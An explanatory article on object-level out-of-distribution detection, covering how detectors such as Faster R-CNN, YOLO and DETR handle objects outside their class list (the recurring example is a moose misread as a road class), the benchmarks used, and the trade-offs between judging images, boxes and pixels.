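# Detecting unknown objects inside an image: out-of-distribution detection at the object level

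## Object detectors, known classes and unknown objects

Object detection means finding the objects in an image and naming each one. An object detector returns a list of detections, each with a rectangular box, a class name and a confidence between 0 and 1. The class names come from a list that the developers fix before training. Classes on that list are the known classes, and objects that belong to them are in-distribution (ID). An object of any other class is an unknown, or out-of-distribution (OOD), object. Object-level OOD detection is the task of deciding, for each detection separately, whether the object in the box belongs to a known class.

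Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, use a picture of a moose to illustrate why detectors need to recognise unknown objects. They trained their detector on BDD100K, a collection of road scenes with ten labelled classes: pedestrian, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle, traffic light and traffic sign. Although none of these is an animal, the detector draws a box around the moose and labels it as one of the ten classes with high confidence. This detection has the same format as a correct one, so the software that plans the car's path cannot distinguish between them. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, attributes such overconfidence to training that minimises errors on known data alone.

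### One image through a two-stage detector

The detector in the moose example is a Faster R-CNN, a design that Ren, He and colleagues introduced in *Faster R-CNN* (2015). It works in two stages. One network proposes regions that may hold an object, then a second classifies each region and corrects its box.

Both stages use the same backbone, a convolutional network that turns the image into a feature map. The feature map is a coarse grid where each position holds a list of numbers describing the patch of image around it. For a 1000 by 600 pixel image, the original version produces a grid of about 60 by 40 positions.

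A small region proposal network then slides over the grid. At each position it uses nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, or roughly 20,000 for the whole image. For each anchor it outputs an objectness score and four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor towards a nearby object. The term "objectness" is a little misleading. Ren and colleagues define it as membership of the set of object classes, as opposed to background, so the score comes from the labels of the known classes rather than from a general notion of what an object is.

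The training rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and two squares of equal size, one shifted sideways by half its width, have an IoU of one third. An anchor counts as an object if its IoU with some labelled box exceeds 0.7 or is the highest of any anchor, and as background if its IoU with every labelled box is below 0.3. Anchors in between do not contribute to the loss. An unlabelled moose standing alone in a training image would therefore serve as an example of background.

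Neighbouring anchors overlap, so many proposals cover the same object. Non-maximum suppression reduces this duplication. It keeps the proposal with the highest score, deletes every other proposal whose IoU with it exceeds a limit (0.7 here), and repeats this on the remaining proposals. About 2,000 proposals are left, and Ren and colleagues passed the best 300 to the second stage in their main tests.

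The second stage reuses the network from *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015). For each proposal, it takes the matching part of the feature map, divides it into a fixed grid, typically 7 by 7 cells, and keeps the largest value in each cell. This gives the next layers inputs of the same size for large and small proposals. Those layers condense the values into a feature vector for the box, which feeds two output layers. One produces a score for each of the K known classes and one for background. The other produces four corrections to the box for each known class, since the best outline for a bus may differ from that for a bicycle.

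The raw class scores are called logits. They can take any value, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities. With f_k for the logit of class k:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

where the sum runs over all K + 1 outputs. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. So do logits of 14, 11 and 10, because adding the same amount to every logit cancels out. The probabilities express how the classes compare with one another, and the overall level of the logits is lost. They must also add up to 1. For the moose this means that the whole probability goes to the ten road classes and background, however poorly all eleven fit.

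Girshick uses p_k as the detection's confidence for class k and runs non-maximum suppression again, this time separately for each class. The detector also discards detections whose confidence falls below a threshold. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers usually choose the threshold that gives the best accuracy on test images of the known classes. They choose it without considering unknown objects, though it determines how many of those objects have a box in the detector's output.

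This accuracy is measured as mean average precision (mAP). For each class, the evaluator sorts the detections by confidence. A detection counts as correct if it overlaps a labelled object of that class enough, for instance with an IoU of at least 0.5, and no higher-ranked detection has already been matched to that object. Moving down the ranking gives a curve of precision (the share of detections that are correct) against recall (the share of labelled objects found). Average precision (AP) is the area under this curve, and mAP is the mean AP over the classes. Some benchmarks also average over several IoU thresholds, and papers often write AP for the average over both classes and thresholds. Du and colleagues report an mAP of 48.7% for their ordinary Faster R-CNN on PASCAL-VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, and 31.2% on BDD100K. The detectors used in much of the OOD research therefore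 make many mistakes on known classes too.

### How YOLO and DETR differ

YOLO detectors omit the proposal stage. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) presented the original version, in which a single network divides the image into 7 by 7 cells. Each cell predicts two boxes and one set of class probabilities, so the network produces 98 boxes in one pass, fast enough to process 45 images a second. Each box also has a confidence, trained to equal the box's IoU with the real object, or zero if there is no object. The final score is this confidence multiplied by the class probability. The network has no background class and instead gives boxes on an empty patch of road a low confidence.

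*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, short for detection transformer, which also works without anchors. DETR starts from a fixed number of learned vectors, called object queries, that exceeds the number of objects expected in an image. A transformer, a network in which every element can use information from every other, combines the queries with the image features. Each query then produces either a box with a class or the label "no object", which serves as the background class. During training, an algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing of predictions with labelled objects that gives the closest overall match, and the model learns to label the remaining predictions "no object". Because only one prediction is matched to each object, duplicates are rare and non-maximum suppression is unnecessary.

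The families have since borrowed from each other. Most YOLO versions still need non-maximum suppression, but YOLOv10 and YOLO26 do not, which *YOLO26* (2026) attributes to DETR-style one-to-one assignment. On the DETR side, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) built *RF-DETR*, the first real-time detector to exceed 60 AP on MS-COCO, a widely used test of everyday scenes.

The output layer matters more than speed for an OOD check. YOLOv10 trains its classes with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision, and RF-DETR also converts each class logit to a score independently. The class scores therefore need not add up to 1, and all of them can be low at once. A check designed for the softmax and background outputs of Faster R-CNN may need changes to work with these detectors.

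All these detectors have a closed list of classes. Open-vocabulary detectors such as GroundingDINO accept class names as text, so a user can add "moose" without retraining. The user still has to think of each class beforehand. Robinson and colleagues note that such models often do badly on classes that were rare in their training data.

### What counts as unknown

The class list settles whether an object is unknown. A horse is a known object for a detector trained on PASCAL-VOC and an unknown one for a detector trained on BDD100K. Four public datasets supply the lists and the images for much of the published work:

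- PASCAL-VOC, whose history Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, review, consists of Flickr photographs with boxes for twenty classes: people, six kinds of animal, seven of vehicle and six of household object.
- BDD100K, by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018), contains 100,000 driving videos of 40 seconds each, recorded in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other parts of the United States, with boxes for the ten road classes in one frame of each video.
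- MS-COCO, which Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, assembled from cluttered everyday scenes, has 328,000 images, 91 object types and on average 7.7 labelled objects per image, against 2.3 in PASCAL-VOC.
- OpenImages is the largest: *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) lists 15.4 million boxes for 600 classes on 1.9 million images.

The VOS benchmark, introduced by Du and colleagues, takes its known classes from PASCAL-VOC or BDD100K and its unknown objects from subsets of MS-COCO and OpenImages. The MS-COCO subset must be chosen with some care because Lin and colleagues deliberately included every PASCAL-VOC class in MS-COCO.

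An object can be unknown even if it appeared in the training images. A litter bin on the pavement of a BDD100K scene has no label, so the detector learns to treat it as background. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) calls such objects "known unknowns" and separates them from objects that were absent from training. Both the bin and an object absent from training, such as a moose, are unknown objects in the sense used here because they lie outside the class list, but the detector has been trained to ignore only the bin.

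A car in fog still belongs to a known class, even if the detector was trained only on clear-weather images. Researchers usually call a change in conditions covariate shift and a change in classes semantic shift, and only semantic shift produces unknown objects. Covariate shift can still make a detector less accurate. Yu and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN on 30,000 daytime images from BDD100K and measured an AP of 30.6 on daytime images and 23.6 on non-daytime images. They interpret the gap as a sign that the two domains differ. Much of it may be due to the difficulty of dark images, because a detector trained on 30,000 non-daytime images reached only 25.3 on the same non-daytime test.

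A car at night is still a known object, so a check that flags it as unknown is wrong. An operator may well want a warning about fog or darkness too, but that needs its own monitor and test. Mixing the two makes results hard to interpret. If the known objects in a test all come from sunny streets and the unknown ones from dim interiors, a check can score well by responding to the lighting.

### The task, stated formally

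Du and colleagues put the problem as a yes-or-no decision about each detection. Let x be the image, b a box that the detector has predicted in it, and y one of the K known classes. The detector estimates where the boxes are, p(b | x), and what each one contains, p(y | x, b). The OOD check adds a third quantity, g:

- g = 1 if the object in b belongs to one of the K known classes;
- g = 0 if it belongs to none of them.

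The check computes an ID score S(x, b), which is higher when the object is more likely to belong to a known class. It accepts the detection as known if S(x, b) is at least a cut-off γ and flags it as unknown otherwise. A common choice is the γ at which 95% of ID detections pass. About one in twenty detections of known objects is then wrongly flagged as unknown, which on a busy street could mean a false alarm in almost every frame.

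g does not record whether the detector chose the right class. If the detector labels a truck as a bus, g is still 1, because both classes are on the list. The definition also does not cover a box with no real object in it, such as one drawn around a reflection in a puddle. Montoya and colleagues point out that the usual scores measure how well a check picks out wrong detections, which may or may not be the same as detections of unknown objects.

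The system applies the confidence threshold first, then applies γ to the remaining boxes. If the detector gives the moose a confidence just under the threshold, the system discards the box without computing S and reports an empty road, so a better ID score cannot prevent this error.

Du and colleagues acknowledge the restriction. They want any box the detector draws to hold a known object, and producing boxes for unknown objects is outside their focus. The restriction is large in practice. When Montoya and colleagues ran a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K over the OpenImages part of the VOS benchmark, 59% of the images had no detections above the threshold. That figure does not include unknown objects missed in images where the detector boxed something else. Open-set object detection is the wider task of detecting known objects while also localising unknown objects and labelling them as unknown.

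## Whether to judge the image, the object or the pixel

Image classifiers give one answer per image, and most early out-of-distribution (OOD) checks did the same, labelling the whole picture in-distribution or OOD. Du and colleagues give two reasons for judging each object instead. First, an image can be unfamiliar in one region and ordinary everywhere else, so a single label for it is ambiguous. Second, locating the unfamiliar region could allow a safer response. For example, a self-driving car could brake or steer to avoid a moose it had located, but if the check flagged only the whole image, the car would have to guess or hand over control. Du and colleagues offer this second reason as motivation and don't test it. Their experiments measure how well a check separates known from unknown objects, without a vehicle acting on the result.

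### Three readings of an image-level label

"This image is OOD" has at least three plausible readings:

- The image contains at least one unknown object.
- Most of the objects in the image are unknown or, in the strictest version, all of them are.
- The scene as a whole looks unlike the training images, whatever objects it contains.

For a detector trained on BDD100K, an image of a city street with eleven cars and a moose is OOD if one unknown object is enough, but ID if the label follows the majority of objects. A forest road with two moose and one car is OOD by majority, but ID if every object must be unknown for an image to count as OOD. A street with twelve cars in thick fog is ID by any count of objects, yet it may look quite unlike the training images. These definitions give the same label mainly for simple images, such as a moose that fills the frame.

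If an image counts as OOD whenever it contains at least one unknown object, nearly every street image is OOD under the BDD100K class list, which has no trees, benches or litter bins. This definition seems to fit driving best, but it is useless there unless somebody decides which unknown objects matter, and that decision is already a judgement about individual objects.

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, leave the choice to the user. They point out that most ImageNet pictures of a stretcher also show people, so a check that accepts only single-object images would be impractical. Their method uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in a common space. It compares the whole image with a short description of each known class, applies a softmax and keeps the highest value. It then does the same for each cell of a 14 by 14 grid and keeps the highest value over all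 cells and classes. The ID score is

S = S_global + λ · S_local

Raising λ shifts the method from favouring images that a known object dominates to accepting images with a known object anywhere in them. Miyai and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for ImageNet and 1 for the more cluttered MS-COCO and PASCAL-VOC.

With MS-COCO as known data, adding the local term reduced the average FPR95 from 74.0% to 62.2%. FPR95 is the share of OOD examples that a check accepts when its cut-off accepts 95% of ID examples. Every ID image in this test contained objects of one known class and at least one unknown object, so a good result means accepting images with unknown objects in them. That is right for finding stretchers but wrong for finding moose. Both terms measure evidence for known classes, so no value of λ makes the score a test for a small unknown object beside a large known one.

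### Combining twelve boxes into one score

A system could also score every box and then combine the scores into one number for the image. Suppose the detector finds eleven cars, each with an ID score of 0.95, and a moose with 0.10. The average is

(11 × 0.95 + 0.10) / 12 ≈ 0.88

If fog lowers the scores of twelve cars to 0.88 each, their average is also 0.88, so no cut-off on the average can separate the two images. The moose calls for a reaction to one animal, whereas the fog calls for lower speed and perhaps less trust in all of the detector's output.

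Taking the minimum separates them easily (0.10 against 0.88), but it also causes false alarms. At the usual cut-off γ, each known box has a 5% chance of scoring too low. If errors are independent, the minimum would flag 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46% of ordinary images with twelve boxes and 64% of those with twenty. Bringing the rate for twelve-box images down to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.43% per box, and therefore a much lower γ, which more unknown objects would pass.

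Errors within one image are unlikely to be fully independent, since low sun or rain can affect many boxes at once. Correlated errors would reduce the share of flagged images, at best to 5% if all the boxes in an image always failed together.

A check that reports each box separately makes the same errors as one that rejects the whole image, but they do less damage. If it wrongly marks one car as unknown in an image with twelve detections, the other eleven remain usable, whereas rejecting the image loses all twelve. The planner also still has the doubtful object's location and can treat it as an obstacle, which it should do with a car anyway.

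Ge, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Building One-class Detector for Anything*, tested a different combination, the difference between the highest and lowest box scores. This difference is 0.85 for the street with the moose and 0 for the foggy street. They used 1,743 ImageNet images with more than one box and tried to pick out those that mixed a known class, such as dogs, with other objects. They measured AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random example of one group above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores for the whole image reached only 0.46 to 0.58. With one of their box scores, the difference reached 0.69 for separating mixed images from dog-only images and 0.87 for separating them from images without dogs. For birds, the figures were 0.88 and 0.85.

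These results support scoring boxes, with some reservations. Ge and colleagues obtained the boxes from the open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO by giving it the names of common non-dog classes as well as "dog". In practice, a detector would not be given the name of an unexpected object such as a moose. The whole-image scores were also surprisingly near chance at distinguishing mixed images from either kind of unmixed image. A score that separates dogs from other things should place mixed images between the two. Finally, the difference is 0 for an image that contains only a moose, so it cannot be the only check.

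### How mixed images distort classification tests

Giving each image one label causes problems even when the model is an image classifier. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found this in *In or Out?* when they examined OOD test sets for classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. The OOD images in these sets are supposed to contain no known object, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each dataset and left out the unclear cases. Known classes appeared in 59.5% of the images from Places and 57.0% of those from Species, two widely used sets, but in only 4.9% of those from OpenImage-O.

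Some of this overlap comes from carelessly chosen classes. Places includes "hayfield" as an unknown class, although "hay" is one of the ImageNet classes. The rest comes from objects that happen to be in the image, such as a plane in a picture of the sky, and comparing class names cannot reveal these.

The errors favour weaker models. One test image shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, but the background contains oranges, which are an ImageNet class. A strong vision transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence to accept the image, which the test counted as a mistake. An older ResNet-50 classified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was low enough to reject the image, which the test counted as a success.

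A check that accepted every Species image with a known object and rejected all the others would be perfect under the definition, yet its measured false positive rate would be about 57%. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, the false positive rate fell by 25.6 percentage points for a simple check based on the highest softmax probability and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis method, which measures the distance to the known classes in feature space. Contamination had therefore made both methods look worse and hidden part of the difference between them.

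Their replacement, NINCO, has 5,879 images in 64 unknown classes. They checked every image by hand and left out any that also contained known objects. This makes the image-level labels valid, but it also means that results on NINCO can't be used to predict how an OOD check will treat a street with eleven cars and a moose. If each object had its own label, the flying fox could be OOD and the oranges ID, and the picture could stay in the test. An object-level test loses this benefit if its builders copy a single image label onto every box in the image.

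### What multi-label OOD detection leaves undecided

A multi-label classifier lists all the known classes in an image without locating them. It seems a natural compromise, because it accepts that images contain several objects. Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021), in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*, define an image as OOD if it contains none of the known classes. Their score, JointEnergy, adds up the evidence for every class:

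S(x) = Σ_k log(1 + exp(f_k))

where f_k is the logit of class k. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives three of them a logit of 4 and the other seven −4. The score is about 12.2. With only one class at 4 it is about 4.2, so several known objects push an image further towards ID. Every term is positive, and a moose therefore contributes nothing negative to the sum. It can lower the score only indirectly, by changing the logits of the known classes.

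The sum works well for its intended task. Wang and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 33.5% with MS-COCO as the known data and ImageNet pictures as the OOD data. The best alternative, which used only the largest logit, had an FPR95 of 43.5%.

Zolfi, Amit and colleagues (2022) use ideas from object detection in *YolOOD*. They remove the box outputs from YOLOv5, which divides the image into three grids of different fineness. For each cell, the model then predicts an objectness score and a score for every known class. It is trained to predict high objectness for cells on labelled objects and low objectness for cells on background or unlabelled objects. These low-objectness cells serve as negative examples, so training doesn't require a separate set of OOD images.

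To score an image, YolOOD multiplies objectness by class score in every cell. For each class, it takes the best cell in each of the three grids and adds their values. The highest total over all classes is the ID score, which lies between 0 and 3. With PASCAL-VOC as known data and images from Objects365, another detection dataset, as OOD data, YolOOD had an FPR95 of 16.4%. JointEnergy had 27.9% on a classifier of similar size with the same backbone. The gap was smaller with MS-COCO as known data, where YolOOD had 11.5% and JointEnergy 14.8%.

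Zolfi and colleagues chose OOD images with several objects because earlier tests had used simpler pictures, but they kept the rule that none of those objects may belong to a known class. An image with both known and unknown objects therefore counts as ID. If one car on the street produces a value of 0.9 in each of the three grids, the total is 2.7, and YolOOD classifies the image as ID regardless of what is beside the car. According to Ge and colleagues, all the earlier multi-label methods they knew of were designed to detect only images without any known object.

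YolOOD produces a map of objectness, but the map locates only known objects. Training gives low values to both unknown objects and empty background, so a moose and a patch of road can look the same on the map.

### Where a whole-image check is the right choice

Some failures affect the whole image. If the camera delivers a black frame, the detector draws no boxes, so a box-level check has nothing to score. Bitterwolf and colleagues include synthetic images in their tests to expose weaknesses that could matter after, for instance, a camera failure. Many OOD checks did badly on these supposedly easy images, particularly methods that worked well on natural photographs. A good benchmark result is therefore no evidence that a check will detect a broken camera, and a direct test for black or frozen frames is likely to be simpler and more dependable.

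The choice is less clear when the weather or place is unfamiliar. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, argue for accepting or rejecting the whole image before using any detections. In a safety-critical system, they argue, a detector should flag an unfamiliar scene for human intervention instead of producing unreliable boxes. They also consider object-level tests poorly defined, because training images are full of unlabelled objects, and background can't be clearly separated from OOD objects without a label for every pixel.

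The class list settles part of this second argument, since it makes an unlabelled litter bin an unknown object. But annotators still have to decide whether a shadow, a poster or a pile of leaves is an object at all, which is harder. Judging whole images avoids that decision but means accepting mixed images.

Their test contains 45,000 ordinary images with known objects, three copies of this set with fog, blur, noise or other corruptions at increasing severity, and 110,000 OOD images without any known object. The detector should accept the ordinary images and the copies with mild or moderate corruption, and reject the OOD images. It may also reject the most severely corrupted copies, which might not contain enough information for reliable detection.

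Oksuz and colleagues then compared ways of combining box confidences into one score. For a Faster R-CNN trained on driving images, averaging all boxes gave an AUROC of 84.1%, while averaging the three most confident boxes, the method they adopted, gave 97.3%. They attribute the lower result to noise, since the detector may return up to 100 boxes for a handful of objects.

If the ID scores in the earlier example are read as confidences, this rule gives the street with the moose a score of 0.95 and the foggy street 0.88. The foggy street looks more suspicious, and the moose does not affect the score. The rule works well for deciding whether the detector can recognise anything in the scene, but not for finding a single unknown object among known ones.

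Even for whole images, performance depends on how much the unknown objects differ from the training data. A general-purpose Faster R-CNN reached 99.8% on photographs of house numbers but 83.7% on Objects365, whose everyday scenes are closer to its training data. The confidences also fell as image corruption became more severe, and images with lower confidences had a lower AP. This supports using the confidences to decide when to stop relying on the detector.

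Choosing the cut-off normally requires OOD images, which a developer may not have. Oksuz and colleagues made substitutes by blacking out all the labelled objects in their validation images. For the general-purpose Faster R-CNN, the cut-off chosen with these substitutes gave a balanced accuracy of 87.7%, compared with 83.2% for a cut-off that accepts 95% of ID images. Balanced accuracy combines the shares of correctly accepted and correctly rejected images.

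However, low confidence alone is not enough to tell why a classifier is uncertain. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose between the known classes, not whether the input belongs to any of them. For example, a blurred vehicle may be hard to identify as a car or a truck even though it is one of the two. The cause may not matter much if the only decision is whether to hand over to a human.

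The same criticism applies to boxes. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped so much that a check based on feature distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A box around the dog would specify which object to judge, but it would not add the features needed to tell dogs from cats.

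### Debris and other things that do not fit a box

Judging objects by their boxes assumes that each object has a clear extent and fills much of its box. Zolfi and colleagues note that boxes often include background, so they trained only the central cells of each box as object cells. The problem can be severe for road debris. A plank that is 200 pixels long and 10 pixels wide, lying diagonally in the image, needs a box of about 148 by 148 pixels. The plank covers only 9% of that box, so the box's features may describe mostly road.

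Spilled gravel has no obvious outline. One annotator may box only the main heap, at 200 by 200 pixels, while another includes the scattered stones around it, at 300 by 300 pixels. The IoU of these two boxes is 0.44. If the test uses the larger box and a threshold of 0.5, a detector that predicts the smaller box is counted as missing the object. The number of objects is also arbitrary, since an annotator could label the gravel as one spill or as a hundred stones.

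A pixel mask avoids both problems. Every pixel gets an ID score, and the mask covers the region where scores are low, whatever its shape. The detector does not need to draw a box first. Complete pixel labels would also resolve Oksuz and colleagues' objection about the line between objects and background, and Zolfi and colleagues suggest pixel-wise annotation for future work. Some road benchmarks already label unknown objects pixel by pixel.

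Masks take longer to draw than boxes, and even a low error rate produces many false alarms. A 1280 by 720 image has 921,600 pixels, so an error rate of 1% wrongly marks about 9,200 of them. A further step has to separate real obstacles from scattered errors and group the remaining pixels into objects. Two deer standing close together may be grouped as one region, which matters if the planner needs to predict how each will move. For an animal or a vehicle with a clear outline, a box is usually enough and is easier to track from frame to frame.

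A driving system can use both a whole-image check, to decide whether to trust the detector, and a box or pixel check, to locate particular hazards. Each check needs its own cut-off and test.

| Decision | Unit to judge | Reason | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the camera working? | Image | A fault can affect the whole frame and leave no boxes | OOD checks that do well on photographs may miss it |
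| Should the system stop relying on the detector in this weather or place? | Image | The answer applies to all detections at once | A few confident boxes can hide an unknown object |
| Does a photograph contain any known class? | Image, with a multi-label check | One known object is enough to accept it | Mixed images count as ID |
| Does this detected object belong to a known class? | Object | The result has a position, and a false alarm affects one detection | The detector must first draw a box |
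| Which recorded images should people search for new objects? | Object, then the lowest score per image | One unknown object is enough to select the image | False alarms increase with the number of boxes |
| Is there debris on the road, whatever its shape? | Pixel | A mask follows irregular outlines and needs no box | Labels are costly, and pixels still need grouping into objects |

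## What a detector does with an object it was not trained on

A box-level check can only score the boxes a detector outputs, so its value depends on what the detector does with an unknown object such as a moose. There are three possible outcomes:

- **Known class:** the detector draws a box around the moose and gives a known class, such as horse, enough confidence to pass the threshold.
- **Discarded:** the detector draws a box, but no known class reaches the threshold, so the system drops it.
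- **Never boxed:** none of the detector's boxes fits the moose, even before the threshold applies.

Whether a detector discards a box or never produces one, the final output shows the same empty road. Lowering the threshold can recover a discarded box but not a missing one, so the two errors need different remedies. Detectors also sometimes draw a known-class box on plain background. This related error, called a phantom detection, involves no unknown object.

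### Why a moose becomes a horse

Suppose the known classes are horse, car and person, and the box around the moose gets a logit of 4 for horse, −1 for car, 0 for person and 1 for background. The softmax turns these invented values into

p_horse = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁻¹ + e⁰ + e¹) ≈ 54.6 / 58.7 ≈ 0.93

A real horse might have a logit of 9, which gives a probability above 0.999 if the other three logits stay the same. The moose and the horse both pass any ordinary confidence threshold. A threshold of 0.95 would remove the moose, but also every distant or half-hidden horse that scores 0.93. The gap between them is much clearer in the logits (4 against 9), which is why some OOD checks, such as the energy score, use logits directly.

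The background class often doesn't help here, although it should. If the moose's background logit were 5 instead of 1, background would get 0.73 and horse 0.27, so a detector with a threshold of 0.25 would still report a horse. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, explain that detectors with a background class compare each known class with the threshold separately, without checking whether background scored higher. They skip this check because background can outscore the correct class even on known objects.

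Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, tried the stricter rule on a Faster R-CNN, discarding every box whose highest score was background. On BDD100K, precision rose from 61.3% to 76.2%, while recall fell from 71.6% to 63.9% and mAP from 26.4% to 25.2%. Most of the discarded boxes were false detections. In the moose example, the rule removes the false horse detection but leaves the moose undetected.

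Detectors that score each class independently can give every class a low score, but they are not guaranteed to. A horse logit of 4 becomes a score of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.98, even higher than with the softmax. Dhamija and colleagues call the underlying problem open-space risk, meaning that a classifier also assigns classes in parts of the feature space far from any training example. In a linear output layer, the horse logit keeps rising as the features move in the "horse" direction, even beyond the features of any real horse.

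### Why other unknown objects disappear

Training also teaches the detector to suppress unknown objects. If the training images contain unlabelled litter bins, an unknown object that resembles them will probably get a low score for every known class.

This suppression is incomplete. Fontanel, Tarantino and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection*, found that the region proposal network of a Faster R-CNN proposed unlabelled objects with high confidence. They attribute this to the network's task of finding objects without naming them. Dhamija and colleagues found that YOLO detectors also gave many unknown objects high objectness scores, although the detectors are trained to give such scores only to known objects. An unknown object can therefore pass the first stage and be discarded later, when the detector assigns classes and filters boxes.

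Du notes that the number of ignored objects can depend heavily on the overlap limit for non-maximum suppression as well as on the confidence threshold. If the moose stands partly behind a horse and the detector labels both as horses, non-maximum suppression may treat the moose's box as a duplicate and delete it, even if the box has a high score.

### Objects that resemble the foreground or the background

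Whether the detector boxes or ignores an unknown object depends largely on what the object resembles. Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, set this out for a detector that finds cars, pedestrians and cyclists in laser scans. They call the classes it should find foreground and everything it should ignore background. They then ask whether the training data represent the object and whether the detector boxes it, which gives eight types:

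| Object | Boxed | Not boxed |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground, represented in training | Correct detection | Missed known object |
| Foreground, not represented | An unusual cyclist with a dog on his back, found | A person in a costume, missed |
| Background, represented in training | A common traffic cone, labelled pedestrian | A common bush, ignored |
| Background, not represented | An uncommon bike rack, labelled pedestrian | An uncommon object, ignored |

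Huang and colleagues count every type outside the first row as OOD. If an object is unknown only when its class is missing from the class list, the cyclist with the dog and the person in the costume are known, however unusual, and only the last two rows contain unknown objects.

The last row shows why novelty alone doesn't predict the outcome. The training data contain nothing like the object, so the detector has to place it on one side or the other of a boundary it learned from different objects. In laser scans, the detector labelled a bike rack as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.86 and a signboard as a pedestrian with 0.74. It might equally well treat a mattress lying flat on the road as background. Montoya and colleagues found that in camera images, too, detectors more often confuse near unknowns with known classes and more often ignore far ones.

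Researchers disagree on whether ignoring an unknown object is an error. Huang and colleagues set aside undetected background objects because, in their view, such objects don't affect the detector or the systems that use its output. Dhamija and colleagues likewise want detectors to reject everything outside the class list. Fontanel and colleagues object that a car trained on city scenes could hit a wild animal on a country road because its detector had treated the animal as background. A detector is right to ignore a bush beside the road, but ignoring an animal in the lane is a serious failure unless another sensor or program detects it.

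This choice also affects the tests. Huang and colleagues inserted unknown objects into recorded street scenes but kept only those that the detector boxed with a confidence above 0.3. Such a test can compare checks on boxed objects, but it can't measure how many objects the detector misses.

### Boxes with no object in them

Dhamija and colleagues show a phantom detection in which a detector labelled a patch of plain background as a train with a confidence of 0.86. Standard accuracy tests count this error the same way as labelling an elephant as a cow, since both lower precision.

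An object's surroundings may be one cause of false detections. Wu and colleagues examined a YOLOv10 trained on PASCAL-VOC and found that many of its false bird detections came from green scenes full of trees. Maps of the network's features showed strong activity on vegetation and edges instead of on the object. Their explanation is that the detector had learned to report a bird when an image contained either a bird or a bird's usual surroundings. The same shortcut could explain why it labelled a monkey on grass as a bird. The maps are only suggestive, though, because they show where the features are strong but not which ones produced the label. Editing the trees out of the images and running the detector again would test the explanation more directly.

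### The first measurements

Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017), in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*, counted open-set errors, which are detections that give an unknown object the name of a known class. They trained SSD, a one-stage detector with a background class, on MS-COCO and tested it on 30,000 computer-generated images of indoor scenes. The scenes contained 182 object classes, 100 of them unknown to the detector. The ordinary SSD made 18,331 open-set errors at its best F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

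They wanted to know whether the detector's uncertainty could expose these errors. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, and developers normally disable it after training. Miller and colleagues left it on and passed each image through the network up to 42 times, so that every pass used a slightly different network. They grouped boxes with an IoU of at least 0.95, averaged the class probabilities in each group and calculated the entropy:

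H(q) = −Σ_i q_i log q_i

where q_i is the average probability of class i. Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when several classes share it. They rejected groups whose entropy was above a cut-off.

When the detector gives the moose a horse probability of 0.93, the entropy is about 0.31. If every pass gives the same probabilities, averaging changes nothing and the detector still labels the moose a horse. If horse and car swap probabilities in half of the passes, each averages 0.47 and the entropy rises to 0.92. Averaging therefore helps only when the network's probabilities vary from pass to pass.

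In the most favourable comparison, ten passes with a cut-off that matched the ordinary SSD's F1 score reduced the number of open-set errors by 55%, to 8,225. With the cut-off that gave the best F1 score, ten passes produced 20,991 errors and 42 passes produced 32,034, both more than the ordinary detector. F1 rose from 0.220 to 0.270 with ten passes and 0.309 with 42, because the extra passes found more known objects. A simpler entropy test on a single pass left 12,638 errors with an F1 score of 0.227, and it avoided repeated passes, which took 0.05 seconds each.

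Miller and colleagues also tried dropout sampling on 75 images from a robot on a university campus. In one image, the ordinary detector labelled a drinks shelf as a refrigerator four times. Dropout sampling removed all four errors and kept one correct detection of a person. The single-pass entropy test left two of the errors and removed the correct detections of the person.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it relies on counting open-set errors, and a detector that ignored every unknown object would make none. Dropout sampling can also substantially reduce the accuracy of Faster R-CNN, so *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* tested it only on RetinaNet, a one-stage detector.

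Dhamija and colleagues proposed the first test protocol for detectors in open-set conditions. One of its settings combines the PASCAL-VOC test images with 4,952 MS-COCO images that contain none of the twenty PASCAL-VOC classes. Fontanel and colleagues later reused this setting. Dhamija and colleagues also grouped detectors by how they reject a region. Faster R-CNN and SSD use a background class, YOLO detectors use an objectness score, and RetinaNet makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. Early detectors such as OverFeat had none of these and produced many false detections.

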